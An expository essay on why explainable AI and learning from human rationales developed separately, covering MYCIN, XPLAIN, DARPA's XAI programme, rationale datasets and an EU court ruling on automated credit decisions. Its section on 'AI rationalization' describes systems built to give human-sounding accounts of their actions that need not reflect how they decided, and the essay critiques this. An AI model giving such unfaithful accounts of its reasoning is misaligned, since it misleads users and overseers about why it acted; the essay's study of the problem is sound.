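# Explainable AI and learning from human explanations: why they are treated as separate problems

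## Two directions of explanation, and how their study came apart

Explanations pass between people and machine-learning systems in two directions. A person can give a system the reasons behind a judgement to help it learn to judge better, and a system can explain its output to a person. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately. They call the first "learning from explanations", or "learning with rationales" when the reasons are highlighted passages of text, and the second "explainable AI" (XAI).

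A single film review can illustrate both directions of explanation. The review pans a comedy about three men who sell drugs to raise money, and its label, the answer a classification program should give, is "negative". People can choose passages that justify this label, and check that choice, without a computer. They would probably highlight the remark that "the comic setups are obvious and the payoffs nearly all fall flat". Another good choice would be the warning to anyone who watches sober that "you are bound to recognize how truly awful it is".

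A model here is a mathematical function that takes the text of a review and returns a label. Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. During training, an algorithm runs the model on reviews that people have already labelled and adjusts these numbers until the outputs match the labels more often. Ordinary training supplies only a label for each review, so the algorithm has to compare many reviews to work out which of the thirty or so sentences in a review made it negative. If a person also highlights those sentences, the algorithm can use them as a hint about which parts of the text matter.

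Once trained, the model can produce highlights of its own. Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, from whom this review comes, used a neural network, a model built from layers of simple numerical operations. The network turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called a vector, and combines the sentence vectors into one vector for the whole review, from which it computes the label:

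review vector = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ

Here s₁ is the vector of the first sentence and a₁ is its attention weight, a number that sets how much the sentence counts in the sum. Strout and colleagues used the three sentences with the largest weights as the explanation. One version of their network learned its weights from labels alone, and its top sentence for the drug comedy was plot summary about dealing dope and avoiding the police. A second version also trained on sentences people had highlighted in other reviews, and it ranked the sentence about the failed payoffs first.

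Both versions gave the right label. The plot sentence is a poor explanation of why the review is negative, but it may be a fairly good explanation of why the first model returned "negative", since it counted for most in the sum. Researchers dispute how much attention weights reveal about the rest of the computation. Still, a developer who saw that sentence would have learned something worrying about the model. An explanation of a label is a claim about the task and can be correct when no model exists, while an explanation of a model is a claim about one particular computation and can be accurate even when the reason it reports is silly.

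### Expert systems

The distinction mattered less in the 1970s, when one program could handle both directions of explanation with the same material. MYCIN, a medical program developed at Stanford, recommended antibiotics by chaining together if-then rules. It was an early expert system, a program that stores specialists' knowledge as explicit rules and applies them with a separate component called the inference engine. Adding the knowledge could take several person-years, and because the specialists rarely knew how to program, a programmer had to turn what they knew into rules.

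In *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, Davis (1979) described TEIRESIAS, a program he built to do much of the programmer's work in transferring an expert's knowledge to a medical program. In his diagram, an arrow labeled "explanation" runs from the medical program to the expert, and another labeled "knowledge transfer" runs back. Davis treated explanation as a prerequisite for knowledge transfer, since an expert has to find out what the program already knows, and how it used that knowledge, before adding to it.

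He printed a complete session, dated December 1975. MYCIN had attributed a patient's blood infection to *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert said that *Pseudomonas* should not be on the list and that *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and a species of *Proteus* should. TEIRESIAS then displayed Rule 184, which had led to *Pseudomonas*. Under this rule, if the category of the organism is unknown and the organism is a gram-negative rod that can live with or without oxygen, there is weak evidence (0.3 on MYCIN's scale of certainty) that it is *Pseudomonas*.

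The expert accepted this rule but objected to its first condition, because MYCIN should have been able to work out that the category was Enterobacteriaceae, a large family that includes many gut bacteria. TEIRESIAS then displayed the two rules that might have established that category and marked the condition that had blocked each one. One rule, for instance, covered only infections caught in hospital. The expert judged both rules correct and agreed that neither should have applied to this patient, so the only remaining possibility was that MYCIN lacked a rule.

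He typed in a new rule: if the infection is a primary bacteraemia and the culture comes from a normally sterile site, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS, which processed English mostly by spotting keywords, turned his two conditions into four, and he had to remove the spurious ones. The program also compared his rule with existing rules on the same topic. Most of those mentioned where the organism had entered the body, so TEIRESIAS proposed adding entry through the gut as a condition, and he agreed. The new rule removed three errors when MYCIN ran the case again. MYCIN could now establish the organism's category, Rule 184 no longer applied, and another rule, which had failed earlier because the category was missing, produced the two missing bacteria.

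This was a staged demonstration. Davis had created the fault by deleting an existing rule, and the program addressed the expert at the keyboard as "Dr. Davis". He chose that rule because repairing the fault would show many of the program's features. The session therefore does not show how well practising physicians would have managed, but it does show how the mechanism worked. Rule 184, as displayed on the screen, accurately explained why MYCIN had produced its output, and it was also a medical claim that a specialist could accept or reject. MYCIN consisted of statements about the task, so an explanation of the model was also an explanation of the label, and the expert could reply with a statement of the same kind.

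Davis's approach assumed that experts could understand the program's rules and how it applied them well enough to follow its behaviour, and could then express their own knowledge in the same terms. He called this assumption nontrivial. TEIRESIAS also required the expert to type in why he had added a new rule, because members of the MYCIN project had sometimes come across old rules that seemed to make little sense. TEIRESIAS stored the reason for later human readers, and MYCIN did not use it in making diagnoses.

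Readable rules left some questions about explanation unanswered. In their historical review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) credit William Swartout's XPLAIN (1983) as one of the first systems to distinguish explaining a recommendation from justifying it.

### Explanation-based learning

In the 1980s, machine-learning researchers gave the word "explanation" a stricter meaning. Most learning programs of the time generalised by searching many examples for shared features. Explanation-based learning needed only one example, provided that the program could explain why it belonged to the concept. *Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) defines such an explanation as a proof that the example satisfies the definition of the concept. Besides the example and the definition, the program needs a "domain theory", the rules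 and facts from which it builds the proof. It also needs a specification of the terms in which to state what it learns, so that the result will be easy to apply.

One of their cases is about when it is safe to stack one object on another. The program starts with a definition that says stacking x on y is safe if y is not fragile or if x is lighter than y. This definition is correct but hard to apply, because the object descriptions include volumes, densities and colours but not which of two objects is lighter. The only example is a red box, with volume 1 and density 0.1, on a blue end table. Under the domain theory, weight is volume times density, an end table weighs 5 by default, and one object is lighter than another if its weight is smaller.

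The program first builds the proof. The box weighs 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 and the table weighs 5, so the box is lighter and the stacking is safe. The proof doesn't use colour or ownership, so the program can drop them as irrelevant.

In the second step the program works backwards from the conclusion through each rule in the proof, and determines what must hold for that step to go through with other objects. The particular volume and density give way to variables, v and d. The 5 stays, because it came from a rule about end tables in general. The program ends up with this:

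if x has volume v and density d, and v × d < 5, and y is an end table, then it is safe to stack x on y.

A program that looked for similarities among examples would have had to consider vast numbers of simpler features before trying the product of two of them. The proof gives that product directly. But the learned rule covers only end tables, although the original definition covered any pair of objects, and someone must first write a domain theory good enough to support the proof.

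The explanation in this procedure shows why a label applies, in this case why a pair of objects counts as safe to stack, but no person has to supply or read it. DeJong and Mooney (1986), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, a reply to Mitchell and colleagues, pointed out that the method left open where the explanation comes from. A program might find the proof unaided, or it might watch an expert solve a problem and work out why each action made sense, which is much easier than inventing the solution. They compared the difference to inventing the light bulb from a knowledge of physics versus receiving the hint "try tungsten". DeJong and Mooney counted it as an advantage that, in the second arrangement, the human contributes behaviour and the machine supplies the reasons, because getting experts to articulate their methods had become a bottleneck in building expert systems. TEIRESIAS had instead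 addressed this bottleneck by helping experts to articulate their methods.

DeJong and Mooney also proposed using the proof to correct a concept the program had learned wrongly. Suppose a program has learned that a cup is a stable, liftable, open vessel, and that a handle makes a thing liftable. It will accept a small pail with a suitcase handle across the top as a cup, even though nobody can drink from it comfortably with a hand in the way. The program could go back to its proof, find the step that relied on the handle, and narrow the concept there. They knew of no system that did this yet, but the proposal, like the repair of MYCIN, relied on a stored chain of readable steps in which to locate the mistake.

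### Models without rules

Statistical learning removed that property. According to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for proposals from the US Department of Defense's research agency, early systems could print a trace of their inferences, which served as the basis for an explanation, but they cost too much to build and failed on the complexities of the real world. Later methods, which built their own internal representations from data, worked better but were harder to explain. Mueller and colleagues call the period from the early 1990s to the early 2010s an "Explainability Winter", in which interest in explanation declined along with expert systems, though some work continued on tutoring programs, probabilistic reasoning and systems that reason from past cases. DARPA also funded their review, which they describe as selective, so the dates are best taken as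 rough.

A typical text classifier of the 2000s reduced each film review to a list of 17,744 ones and zeros, one for each word or punctuation mark that it might contain, and learned a weight for every entry. Anyone can print those weights, but the output "negative" is the sum of hundreds of small contributions, and none of them is a statement that a film critic could dispute in the way that Davis's expert disputed MYCIN's conclusions. The usual training procedure could not use written corrections either, so a dissatisfied user could only label more reviews, which might not fix the problem. Neural networks with many layers were even harder to interpret, since most of their numbers do not correspond to words.

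### Two separate restarts

Research on the human-to-machine direction resumed first, as a way to save money. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) started from the cost of labelled examples, which people have to produce by hand. They proposed that annotators also indicate why they chose each label, "at least by coarse hints", by highlighting the words and phrases that supported it. In a negative film review, annotators would highlight whatever would tell someone not to see the film. They called these highlights rationales.

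One of the three researchers highlighted an average of eight or nine passages in each of 1,800 reviews. Training then pushed the classifier to be less sure of a label when a highlighted passage was missing from the review. With 1,600 reviews to learn from, rationales raised accuracy on 200 further reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%, which removed about a third of the errors. Zaidan and colleagues hypothesized from this that in some situations, an hour spent on reasons may be worth more than an hour spent on additional labels.

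Their annotator read only the review being highlighted and did not need to know anything about the classifier, whereas Davis's expert had to read the program's reasoning before he could teach it anything. This made rationales easy to collect and usable with many kinds of learning method. It also meant that the machine no longer had to explain its reasoning, and the 2007 evaluation did not test whether the improved classifier could do so.

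Research on machine-to-human explanation had a different sponsor and different intended users. DARPA formulated its XAI programme in 2015, started it in 2017 and closed it in 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program*). Eleven teams built explainable systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Some teams modified neural networks to make their internal features easier to interpret, some used models with a more readable structure, and some experimented on a finished model from the outside to fit a simpler approximation to it. The explanations were all meant for end users who had to act on the system's output. One of DARPA's examples is an intelligence analyst who must decide whether to investigate activity that software has flagged as suspicious.

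In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha (2019) write that an automatic score would be convenient, but that only experiments with human users can establish whether an explanation is effective. The programme's evaluation scheme covered how satisfied users were with the explanations, how well they could predict what the system would do, how well they performed a task, and whether they trusted the system to the right degree. Teams were to compare users who received explanations with users who did not.

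Correction had a marginal place in DARPA's XAI programme. The programme's manager introduced it to prospective applicants with the slides *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016). In one picture, a user faces an opaque system with six questions, the last of which is "How do I correct an error?" In a second, the same user has an explainable system and six answers, the last of which is "I know why you erred". Knowing why a system erred is different from knowing how to correct it. Elsewhere in the slides, Gunning lists conveying how to correct the system's mistakes as an aim but adds "(perhaps)", and the evaluation scheme lists "correctability" as extra credit. In the call for proposals, DARPA likewise acknowledged many interesting problems in interactive machine learning, the field in which people steer a model while it learns, but was "most interested" in explaining models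 to end users.

Under these goals, a team could meet every main objective of the XAI programme without users teaching its system anything. A researcher on rationales could likewise report complete success with a classifier that gave no explanations. Results in one line of research didn't support or undermine results in the other, which partly explains why so few people followed both.

### The statement of 2019, and how far it was true

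Strout and colleagues studied the two problems together, with a grant from the XAI programme. They wrote that no work connected learning from rationales with improving XAI, although the two were "clearly complementary problems". They tested the connection by asking human judges whether a network trained on rationales highlights better sentences.

Raymond Mooney, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, had written about explanation-based learning with DeJong 33 years earlier; the University of Texas at Austin Artificial Intelligence Lab's *Publications* page lists the 1986 article among his work. The 2019 paper does not mention that history, and its oldest reference is to Zaidan and colleagues in 2007. The omission has a fair technical reason, since learning from a proof based on a hand-written theory and learning from a highlighted sentence in a film review share almost no methods. Still, someone who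 read only the 2019 paper would not learn that researchers had once treated explanation and teaching as two halves of one exchange.

The claim that no work connected the two directions was too strong if taken literally. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010), in *Explanatory Debugging*, were already studying how ordinary users could debug programs that had learned from them. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning*, then built a system that explains each of its predictions to the user, who explains any necessary corrections back. Participants understood the system 52% better, and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently as people who used a conventional learning system. These are the two arrows of Davis's diagram, applied to a statistical model. The model was a naive Bayes text classifier, a very simple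 kind that adds up evidence from individual words as if each were independent of the others. It keeps separate numbers for each word, which a program can display and a user can dispute, so it has some of what made MYCIN's rules correctable and what a deep neural network lacks.

Even among text classifiers trained on rationales, the gap was narrower than the 2019 sentence implies, as the paper's own survey of earlier work shows. In 2016, Tao Lei and colleagues built a model that extracts passages to support its predictions, and scored those passages against the ones that people highlighted. They used human reasons to evaluate the model's explanations, but not to train it. In the same year, Ye Zhang, later one of the 2019 paper's three authors, trained a network on rationales with two colleagues. They suggested that this might improve the network's explanations, but did not test the idea. Strout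 and colleagues were still right that earlier work had not trained a model on people's reasons and then had people judge the resulting explanations.

It was also a fair description of how the research was organised. In its call, DARPA cites the 2015 paper by Kulesza and colleagues as its model for developing an explanation interface, and asks applicants to go beyond it with more complex learning systems and richer explanations. DARPA does not ask them to develop the other half of the system in that paper, in which the user explains something back to the system.

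## What explanation, justification and rationale each claim

Both lines of research use the words "explanation", "justification" and "rationale", but not always for the same things. One way to tell the uses apart is to ask what would make a statement wrong. Suppose a developer points to the sentence about the failed payoffs in the review of the drug comedy. Her answer is wrong as an explanation of the model if that sentence had little effect on the output, and wrong as a justification of the label "negative" if the sentence does not count against the film.

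A true statement fails as a justification if it doesn't support the label. "The film has three main characters" is accurate, for example, but gives no reason to choose "negative". An explanation of a model can leave out a great deal and still be correct. If the sentence about payoffs contributed most to the label, the developer may say so without listing the other thirty sentences.

### Definitions in the literature

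The definitions that come closest to this usage are in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller's (2018) survey of how philosophers and psychologists treat explanation. Miller defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and considers only answers that cite causes. He takes two more definitions from a 2017 survey by Biran and Cotton. Interpretability is "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision", and explaining the decision is one way to provide it. A justification explains why a decision is good, and does not necessarily aim to describe how the system reached it.

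Explanation and justification are easy to confuse in English, as Miller's definition of justification shows by including the word "explains". The word "why" adds to the confusion because it can mean either "how come?" or "what for?", a distinction Miller cites from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Planets are round because of physics, not because anyone had a purpose in making them so, while ball bearings are round because a designer had a reason to make them that way. Similarly, someone who asks "Why did the program refuse the loan?" may want the steps that led to the refusal or the considerations that made refusing sensible, and may not have decided which.

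Other authors distinguish explanation from justification differently, or not at all. *The human-AI relationship in decision-making* (Ferreira and Monteiro, 2021) collects several uses of "justification". Biran himself, writing with McKeown, used it as a synonym for explanation. Hepenstal and colleagues treated it as a type of explanation, the information that lets a user justify selected processes of a system. For Xie and colleagues, who designed a tool to help physicians read chest X-rays, an explanation concerns what goes on inside the system, such as how it processes the pixels of an image. A justification brings in outside information that supports the result, such as the patient's history, how common the diagnosis is, or a contrasting X-ray from someone else. They found that physicians often wanted a justification, which is understandable, since a physician has to decide what is wrong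 with the patient and may have little interest in what happened inside the software.

### Whether an explanation has to be true

In the philosophy of science, an explanation traditionally has to be true. Phlogiston does not exist, so the phlogiston theory never explained why things burn, although it once satisfied chemists. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that explanations of opaque models, such as deep neural networks, cannot meet this condition. He writes that training such a network involves randomness, and that nobody can trace its successes and failures to particular causal paths through its layers. He would rather aim for understanding, which people can gain from simplified models even when those models are false, as scientists do from idealisations.

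The argument from randomness is weak. Chance affects which network comes out of training, but developers can store the finished network, run it again on the same input and inspect every number. After listing a dozen rival definitions, *XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) proposes that explaining means describing facts in a way that helps a person understand, and it counts a network's parameters among those facts. It reserves the word "interpretation" for giving the description a meaning. In its example, a method assigns high scores to the pixels of a chicken's beak, and the interpretation is that the network has detected the beak and associates it with chickens. That interpretation could be wrong even if the scores are correct. Páez's problem is real, but it is mostly due to the size of the network. Anyone with access to a large network can produce any number of true statements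 about it, but very few of them will help the person who asked.

### What XPLAIN added to a trace

Expert systems had the opposite problem. They could describe their steps readably and truthfully and still leave users unsatisfied. Digitalis is a drug that strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but a helpful dose is not much smaller than a poisonous one. In the 1970s, researchers at MIT built the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that recommended doses. It reduced the dose for patients with conditions that make the heart more sensitive to the drug, such as high calcium or low potassium in the blood.

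The program generated explanations by translating its own code into English. If a doctor asked why it had requested the patient's calcium level, it printed that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. It could also print that a calcium level above 10 would set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75. These statements were accurate, but they gave no medical reason for reducing the dose.

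In spring 1979, William Swartout asked medical students and fellows to use the program and voice their questions as they went. One asked, "Why do we want to make a temporary reduction?" Swartout had to answer this himself, explaining that the patient was due for surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) points out that the programmers had used such knowledge to write the code but had not put it into the code, which ran well without it.

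His system, XPLAIN, preserved this knowledge by writing the advisor automatically and keeping a record of how it did so. It started with a set of causal facts and a set of general principles for treating patients. The facts included that low potassium, high calcium and digitalis all increase the heart's "automaticity", the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker, and that this increase can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm. One principle was that if a patient has a condition that can cause a dangerous change, and more of the drug could cause the same change, the doctor should give less of the drug.

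XPLAIN compared this principle with the causal facts, found that high calcium and low potassium both matched it, and wrote a check for each into the new advisor. It also stored the chain that led from the general goal to each check. When a doctor asked the new advisor why it needed the potassium level, it looked up the chain and printed the facts about automaticity and fibrillation, and then the conclusion that the advisor reduces the dose when potassium is low.

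That answer is a justification, because it would be wrong if potassium had no such effect on the heart. It is also a true explanation of how the check got into the program, since XPLAIN derived the check from those facts. It does not describe what happened when the program ran for a particular patient, because XPLAIN wrote the program before any consultation, and the program did not repeat the medical reasoning each time it adjusted a dose.

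### Three uses of "rationale"

In research on text, "rationale" can mean a passage a person highlighted, a passage a model selected, or new text a model wrote.

In 2007, Zaidan and colleagues used "rationale" for the passages an annotator highlights to support a label. A rationale in this sense is wrong if the passage does not support the label. It need not accurately record how the annotator chose the label, since she may decide after reading the first line of a review and then look for passages to highlight.

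In 2016, Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola used the word for passages that a model selects and then relies on. Their system consists of two neural networks. The first, the generator, reads the whole text and marks every word as kept or dropped. The second, the encoder, receives only the kept words and makes the prediction from them. Training adjusts both networks together to reduce a single cost:

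cost = prediction error + λ₁ × (number of words kept) + λ₂ × (number of switches between keeping and dropping)

The researchers choose the weights λ₁ and λ₂. The λ₁ term penalizes long selections and the λ₂ term penalizes scattered words, so the generator tends to pick a few short phrases. Nobody has to highlight words for training, because the prediction error alone indicates whether the kept words were enough.

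This select-then-predict design guarantees that the encoder did not receive the dropped words as input, a claim about the model that no annotator's highlight can support. But the generator did receive them, and its selection does not show why it kept some words and not others. In principle, it could detect from a dropped sentence that a review is negative, then pass on whatever words will lead the encoder to that answer. The guarantee also does not show whether the selected words are good evidence about a film.

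The rationales that language models write are less constrained. *Rationalization for Explainable NLP* (Gurrapu, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023), a survey of such methods, reproduces a question about whether someone packing for a long hike put the food in a recycling centre, a house or a backpack. The accompanying rationale, "a backpack is used to carry food and supplies", is true and supports the right answer. But it would be equally true if the model had chosen "backpack" only because the word often occurs near "hike".

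Gurrapu and colleagues treat "rationalization" as interchangeable with explanation and justification, and write that reading a rationale reveals how the model made its decision. They add that rationalization makes a model inherently explainable even when researchers use it only to improve performance, as Zaidan and colleagues did. Neither claim follows from the methods. Zaidan and colleagues used highlights to train their 2007 classifier, but it output only labels. In the backpack example, someone would have to test the model to find out whether the sentence had anything to do with the answer.

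### Rationalisation on purpose

*Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) proposes "AI rationalization", in which a machine accounts for its actions the way a person would if they had done the same thing. In the paper's usage, "explanation" implies an accurate account of the underlying process, while a rationalisation need not reflect that process but must still give some insight into what the machine is doing.

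Ehsan and colleagues started from the observation that people often lack full access to the reasons for their own behaviour and produce plausible ones when asked. Listeners accept these as some insight into the speaker's mind, and the researchers thought that users might accept the same from a machine. They expected people without technical training to find such rationalisations easy to follow, and thought that human-like communication might also increase users' satisfaction, confidence and rapport with the machine. They also expected rationalisations to be quick to produce, so that a machine could offer them while working with someone in real time. They accepted the loss of accuracy in exchange for this speed, and suggested adding other kinds of explanation where users need more depth.

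They tested this on *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. Twelve people thought aloud while playing it, producing 225 pairs of a move and a remark. From these the researchers wrote a grammar that could generate many similar remarks, and they trained a neural network to translate game situations into such remarks. The network's input was the move, plus the board layout and the frog's position before and after it. The input did not include the values that the game-playing program had calculated for its options. If two programs made the same move on the same board for different reasons, the network would therefore give both the same rationalisation.

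On three test boards, the network's remarks matched the right grammar rule in 69% to 80% of cases, compared with at most 20% for always using the most common rule. Ehsan and colleagues call this accuracy, but it measures whether a remark suits the situation on the board. They also showed 53 people videos of three robots and asked them to imagine depending on the robots to fetch their food. The robots behaved identically, but one gave rationalisations, one only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed numbers. The participants were most satisfied with the rationalising robot. None of the robots gave a true account of its choices in plain language, so the study doesn't show whether people would prefer a rationalisation to such an account.

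One participant praised the rationalising robot for letting people "get into" its mind, but a rationalisation of this kind cannot do that. Miller describes the conflict of interest behind such cases. When explanations are meant to generate trust, a system's designers may care more about persuading users than about conveying the true cause, while the users want to understand the decision. Later researchers separately measure how accurately an explanation conveys the true cause (its faithfulness) and how convincing it is (its plausibility).

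### Four statements about a refused loan

An invented case shows how far these kinds of statement can differ. A lender's program gives every applicant 60 points, deducts 15 for a change of address in the past year and 10 for certain postcodes, and refuses anyone with fewer than 50. A woman who moved six months ago and lives in one of those postcodes scores 35, so the program refuses her. Each month she earns €2,000 after tax, pays €800 in rent and repays €900 on existing debts. The new loan would cost another €350 a month. The program doesn't use her income, her expenses or the letter she sent describing her situation.

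| Statement about the refusal | Kind | What would make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "The program deducted 15 points for your recent move and 10 for your postcode, which left you below 50." | Explanation of the model | The program deducted points for something else |
| "With this loan, your rent and repayments would come to €2,050 a month, which is more than you earn." | Justification | The figures are wrong, or she has savings that would cover the gap |
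| A highlight on the words "I have missed the last two payments on my car" in her letter | Rationale from an annotator | The passage does not support a refusal |
| "I was worried that you would struggle with the payments, so I decided against it." | Rationalisation | A loan officer would not talk this way about such a refusal |

New information can refute one of these statements without refuting another. If her sister turns out to pay half the rent, the justification fails, but the explanation is still correct because the program deducted the same points. If a programmer discovers that the program deducted the 15 points because a bug misread her date of birth, the explanation is wrong, but her budget still falls short, so the justification holds.

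Which statement she receives also affects what she does next. If the lender gives her only the justification, she may spend a year paying off her debts, which would not change her score. From the explanation, she can work out that she would have scored exactly 50 points and received the loan if she had not moved. The explanation should also worry the lender, since the program would approve someone whose budget was just as bad but who had not moved.

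The highlight could mislead her in another way. If the lender displays it next to the decision, she will probably assume that the program read her letter. The same highlight would imply this in a select-then-predict system, but here it would be false. The rationalisation resembles the justification only by luck. The lender could attach the same sentence to the refusal of a well-paid applicant with no debts who had recently moved to the wrong street.

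### Harder cases

Suppose the lender answers her complaint by saying that leading experts on credit designed the program. This describes the program's origin but does not explain how 60 points became 35. It may partly justify relying on the program in general, just as a good cardiologist's reputation is a reason to take the pills. But it has nothing to do with this woman's circumstances, so she can dispute only the experts' competence.

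An appeal to authority can also go out of date. Swartout objected to "canned text", explanations that programmers write in advance and attach to parts of a program, because anyone can change the code without changing the text. If the lender's canned text attributes the 15-point deduction to the experts, and someone later raises the deduction to 25, the text no longer describes the program or justifies the deduction, since the experts never endorsed 25.

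Given the woman's budget, the lender was right to refuse her, but the program reached that decision for a bad reason, using her postcode and moving date. The old Digitalis Advisor provides a milder, real example. It reduced the dose for patients with myxedema, a thyroid disorder, and printed that it was checking "sensitivity due to thyroid-function". By 1981, Swartout no longer thought that thyroid function belonged among the sensitivities. He thought that myxedema impaired the kidneys, so that the drug left the body more slowly. A lower dose makes sense on either account, and the printed trace was accurate, but the medical reason behind it was mistaken. Such a mistake could matter if a program also adjusted the dose for poor kidney function, because it could then reduce the dose twice for the same cause.

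When a system's justification is also its procedure, one sentence can serve as both explanation and justification, but it must still be tested as each. Suppose the lender replaces its points system with a program that adds up rent, repayments and the cost of the new loan, and refuses anyone for whom the total exceeds income. The sentence about the €2,050 is then both the explanation and the justification. MYCIN came close to this, and XPLAIN made it harder for the two to diverge, because it generated the code and the English from the same record. The lender's sentence could still fail as an explanation if a bug made the program add up the wrong figures, or as a justification if the rule were unreasonable because it ignores savings. Similarly, if one of XPLAIN's causal facts had been false, the system would have accurately explained why it had written an unsound check.

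Mueller and colleagues report a related point by the computer scientist Ed Felten, that people may understand how an algorithm works and still want an explanation of how it is consistent with a legal or moral code. More detail about the procedure will not help them, because they are asking for a justification.

### What a refused applicant may demand

Philosophers make a similar distinction for human actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts, and both from reasons that merely explain the action. In Derek Parfit's example, a false belief gives someone a motivating reason to jump into a canal, but he has no normative reason to jump. If the canal is frozen, he even has a normative reason not to jump, but it does not motivate him if he hasn't noticed the ice.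 A reason can also explain an action without being normative or motivating. Tiredness may explain why a loan officer misread a file and refused the applicant, but he did not regard his tiredness as a point in favour of refusing. Justifications give normative reasons, and explanations of a model give explanatory ones. A rationalisation describes a program as if it had motivating reasons, but these have no obvious counterpart in a program that subtracts points, since nothing in it regards a recent move as a consideration.

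In the European Union, a person whom an automated system has refused credit can demand the explanatory reasons. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned an Austrian woman, CK, whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. The information it provided, including a score, indicated that her credit standing was very good, but the actual assessment had found her not creditworthy. The Viennese court handling the dispute took this as a clear sign that the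 information was false, and asked the Court of Justice what information the firm had to give her.

The Court of Justice held that a data subject has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their personal data. The word "actually" excludes both good reasons that the system never used and human-sounding rationalisations. In the invented case, the lender would have to tell the woman that the system used her address and postcode, and could not give the argument about her budget instead.

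The explanation must be concise and intelligible as well as true. The Court held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would qualify. In a press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it suggested that a company could tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. The lender could do this in one sentence by telling the woman that she would have received the loan if she had not moved in the past year. A company would find it hard to comply if its model were so opaque that nobody could tell which data made the difference.

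The Court based this right on the right to contest an automated decision, which people cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. Justification becomes relevant when they contest the decision. Once the woman knows that her postcode lowered her score by 10 points, she can argue that a postcode is a bad reason to refuse anyone a loan. The right to an explanation does not in itself require the lender to prove that its reasons were good.

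Someone still has to check whether the explanation is true. The Court ruled that a company that invokes trade secrets must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. In CK's case, an expert appointed by the Viennese court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify what the firm told her. Checking a claim about a scoring system requires seeing how it scores other people, whereas bank statements are enough to check a claim about an applicant's budget.

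## What people supply when asked to explain a label

People can explain a label without a model, so researchers can collect their explanations in advance. A typical record contains an input, its correct label and someone's reasons for the label. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 such datasets, all but one in English.

Several of these datasets concern natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The largest dataset, e-SNLI, has explanations for about 569,000 sentence pairs. In one pair labeled contradiction, the first sentence is "A white race dog wearing the number eight runs on the track" and the second is "A white race dog runs around his yard".

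Wiegreffe and Marasović distinguish three formats for people's explanations. In a highlight, the annotator marks part of the input, such as the words "track" and "yard". In free text, the annotator writes a sentence, here "A race track is not usually in someone's yard", and can bring in a fact that neither input sentence contains. Structured explanations restrict what the annotator may write. For example, the WorldTree datasets explain the answers to elementary-school science questions with chains of about six simple facts, linked by shared words.

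Researchers use these records in three ways. They add them to the labels as extra training data, as Zaidan and colleagues did with film reviews. They train models on them to write or select explanations. They also use them as ground truth for scoring a model's explanations, usually by measuring how much the two overlap.

The same annotator can include different information in an explanation depending on its format. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) compares the highlights and the free text that annotators gave for the same inference labels. On average, the free text mentioned only 57% of the highlighted words. Many annotators highlighted whole clauses and then discussed only a few words from them.

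### Mechanism, evidence and procedure

Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, sorts explanations by what they convey. His first example is a fact-checking task with the claim that *No Way Out* was released in 1997. One source sentence introduces *No Way Out* as the rapper Puff Daddy's debut album, and the next begins "It was released on July 1, 1997".

An explanation that gives the "proximal mechanism" describes how to get from the text to the label. Here, "It" refers to the album and the date is when the album was released, so the claim is true. An explanation that gives only "evidence" would be the two source sentences. Tan's example of a "procedure" comes from another task, deciding whether two people named in a sentence are married. The sentence contains "Tom Brady and his wife Gisele Bündchen", and the explanation is that the words "and his wife" are between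 the two names.

Tan argues that evidence alone is not an explanation, because it doesn't show how it leads to the label. Someone given the two sentences about the album still has to work out what "It" refers to. English speakers do this so easily that they may not notice they have supplied the missing step. Two annotators could also highlight the same sentence but disagree about how it supports the label, and the dataset would record perfect agreement. Tan still thinks highlights could be useful for training, but would rather call them evidence or rationales than explanations.

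He also separates procedures from explanations, following the psychologist Frank Keil, who points out that people can operate a cash machine without understanding how it works. A programmer could easily turn the rule about "and his wife" into code, but the explanation about the album would be much harder to code. However, applying the rule to "Tom Brady and his wife met Barack Obama" would give the wrong result that Brady is married to Obama. Someone who knew why the phrase indicated a marriage in the original sentence would not make this mistake.

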